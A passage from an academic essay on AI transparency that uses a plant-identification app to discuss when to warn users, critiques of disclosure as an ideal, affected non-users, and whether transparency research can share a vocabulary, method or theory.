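Some proposed frameworks help with this. Liao and Sundar recommend telling people about a system's performance when they first use it, because first impressions tend to anchor later judgements. They also suggest an overview for people who will not read the full documentation. Eiband and colleagues imagine letting users switch between modes, including one that gives practical reasons and another that shows the system's model of them.

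Timing works for a route because the driver can inspect the route before setting off. A hiker has no identification to inspect until they find the plant, and by then it may be too late. The introductory screen can warn hikers that one leaf in ten will get the wrong name, but it can't show them which leaves those will be.

Layering mainly helps users who already suspect a problem, as with progressive disclosure in the E-meter. Users who have never thought to question the app would most need a critical mode, and a smoother app would give them even less reason to question it.

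A better approach is to interrupt people only when a mistake would matter enough to justify it. Suppose an interruption takes half a minute and helps the hiker catch 80% of wrong names. The app has a 10% chance of being wrong about a garden flower, and a mistake would waste one minute. Interrupting would save an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 1, or 0.08 minutes, which is less than the half minute it takes, so the app should just give the name. The app has only a 2% chance of being wrong about a berry, but eating the wrong one would mean a day in bed, or 1,440 minutes. Interrupting would then save an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 1,440, or about 23 minutes, so the app should interrupt. A rule that showed warnings only when confidence was low would instead interrupt the hiker about the flower and not the berry.

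This would remove much of the conflict, since most photos would need no interruption. It would fail if the app's confidence were badly wrong, or if the developers had not considered that the hiker might eat the berry. It also wouldn't protect skills, because someone who quickly gets the correct name for almost every plant has little reason to learn them.

### Objections to a unified account

Some critics think that better displays don't address the main problem. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Ananny and Crawford examine ten limits of transparency as an ideal. They doubt that seeing a system is enough to govern it, and they argue that disclosure may change nothing if nobody has the power to act on it. Disclosure can also expose vulnerable people to harm, and a company can hide an important document among thousands of trivial ones. It also leaves individuals to find and interpret the information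 themselves. Ananny and Crawford would rather hold systems accountable by looking across them, at how people, institutions and software affect one another.

If they are right, a theory of displays can never be complete, because whether a disclosure works depends partly on courts, regulators and markets. This dependence matters much more when people cannot act on what they learn. A hiker who learns that the app confuses maple with poison oak can put the leaf down, but a prisoner who learns how COMPAS weighs housing cannot choose another way to be assessed. The argument shows only that disclosure is not enough on its own, since a regulator with the power to act still needs to know what to act on. Felzmann and colleagues' principles partly answer the objection by adding audits and an obligation to respond.

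Other critics treat transparency as an interaction between parties with their own interests. Flyverbom (2016) describes it as managing what others can see, and disputes the view that disclosure simply brings clarity. For example, the maker of a plant app would be managing what others can see if it published the app's accuracy for maples but not for berries, even if every figure were true.

In *AI and transparency*, Aula and Erkkilä (2024) describe the concept as the subject of a power struggle. Citizens can appeal to transparency to resist a government decision made with AI, companies can appeal to transparent markets to resist regulation, and developers can appeal to openness to release products faster. They also point out that two common goals are in tension, because accountability is meant to regulate how organisations use AI, while promoting trust is meant to make people accept it. A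 theory that measured success by trust would therefore favour the side that wants AI accepted.

This is a good argument against giving transparency a single purpose, but not against common terms. People can discover that they want different things only if they can name them. *Transparency as design publicity*, for example, separates its goal from explaining outputs. It proposes publicising the values behind a system's design, how developers translated them into the system, how well the system performs and whether they apply it consistently, so that the public can judge whether its use is justified. With the plant app, people could ask whether the developers treated all mistakes as equal or tried hardest to avoid calling a poisonous plant safe, which even a perfect explanation of how the app identified one leaf would not tell them.

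A further objection is that most of the five attempts focus on users, although Felzmann and colleagues explicitly include others. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) study AI in public services, such as cameras that read number plates to detect parking violations. The user is a city employee, while the driver, whom they call a "decision subject", only receives a fine. Even the plant app can affect people who never use it, such as a friend who eats the berries that a hiker has identified.

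Murray-Rust and colleagues consider transparency meaningful if it relates to people's lived experience, lets them act, individually or collectively, and is technically possible to produce. They describe Turkopticon, a tool for workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. It showed workers how the people who commissioned tasks behaved, so that they could organise to get better jobs. Guidelines for Amazon's own designers would probably not have led to such a tool because, according to Murray-Rust and colleagues, Amazon deliberately kept the workers apart.

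Writing guidelines for everyone a system affects would help unify them with theories of transparency. A parking fine could include the photo, the rule the driver broke and instructions for contesting the fine, and an evaluator could inspect this letter as easily as a screen. One driver's letter would not show that the cameras misread more plates in one district than another, so residents would also need error totals for each district. Felzmann and colleagues make a similar distinction for social media. Someone whose post is removed needs to know why, while the public needs to know how many posts the company removes and for which violations.

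The three conditions for meaningful transparency are also quite general. They overlap with Hayes and colleagues' definition, which requires information to exist and to be relevant to its audience. These critics therefore offer a common scheme of their own, although they accept the view that the many uses of "transparency" have only a family resemblance. They also acknowledge that studying lived experience makes findings less precise and less predictive.

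### Vocabulary, method or theory

None of these objections rules out a shared vocabulary, and researchers already borrow one another's terms. *It would work for me too* (2022), a study of software developers who use AI to generate code, takes its vocabulary from MATCH and extends the model to include the wider setting in which people come to trust a tool, such as online communities. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) uses MATCH as its theoretical framework. Researchers can share a vocabulary while defining transparency differently, as long as they state what they are making visible, to whom and for what decision. Instead of "The app is transparent", they would write "Beginners can tell which berries the app is likely to get wrong", which someone could test.

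A shared method also looks feasible, because existing work supplies most of the steps. A team could list the people affected, as Felzmann and colleagues advise, and use the framework from Eiband and colleagues to work out what each person wants to know. It could choose an interface element using the companies' guidelines, then use MATCH to consider whether each audience would examine it or just be impressed by it. The standard from Mei and colleagues would help the team catch misleading or hard-to-understand wording. Finally, the team could test whether people accept more correct outputs and fewer wrong ones.

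We still lack evidence that such a method leads to better products. Schelenz and colleagues inspected existing websites, and Liao and Sundar worked through an imaginary app, but neither group measured whether its approach improved a design. A fair test might have 20 teams design the same plant app, half with the full method and half with only a company's guidelines, and then compare how many wrong names users accepted. Even with the method, a company that cannot meet everyone's needs would still have to decide whose come first.

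The case for a single theory is much weaker. The plant app's measures of success include the share of wrong names users accept, the seconds they spend per photo and the number of plants they remember, and improving one can worsen another. Someone has to decide how much of a hiker's time it is worth using to preserve their knowledge of plants. A theory of how transparency works could inform that value judgement but not settle it. The definition from Hayes and colleagues covers more cases than most because it leaves the audience and purpose unspecified, but it excludes transparency-in-use. It helps designers ask the right questions but doesn't predict which display will work.

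A narrower theory of how people decide whether to accept an output is more likely to succeed. MATCH describes how users turn a cue into a judgement, and the effort of checking may explain when they bother to examine the cue. Together, these ideas predict that "it does not have five points" will help a hiker who has the leaf in hand and can count. The same reason should be much less helpful, and possibly harmful, to someone who can't see the leaf and must rely on the app. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same reasons but letting only one group see the leaf. If the prediction held, the theory could guide the designs in the first five rows of the table, but not those for energy use, lost skills or ease of use.
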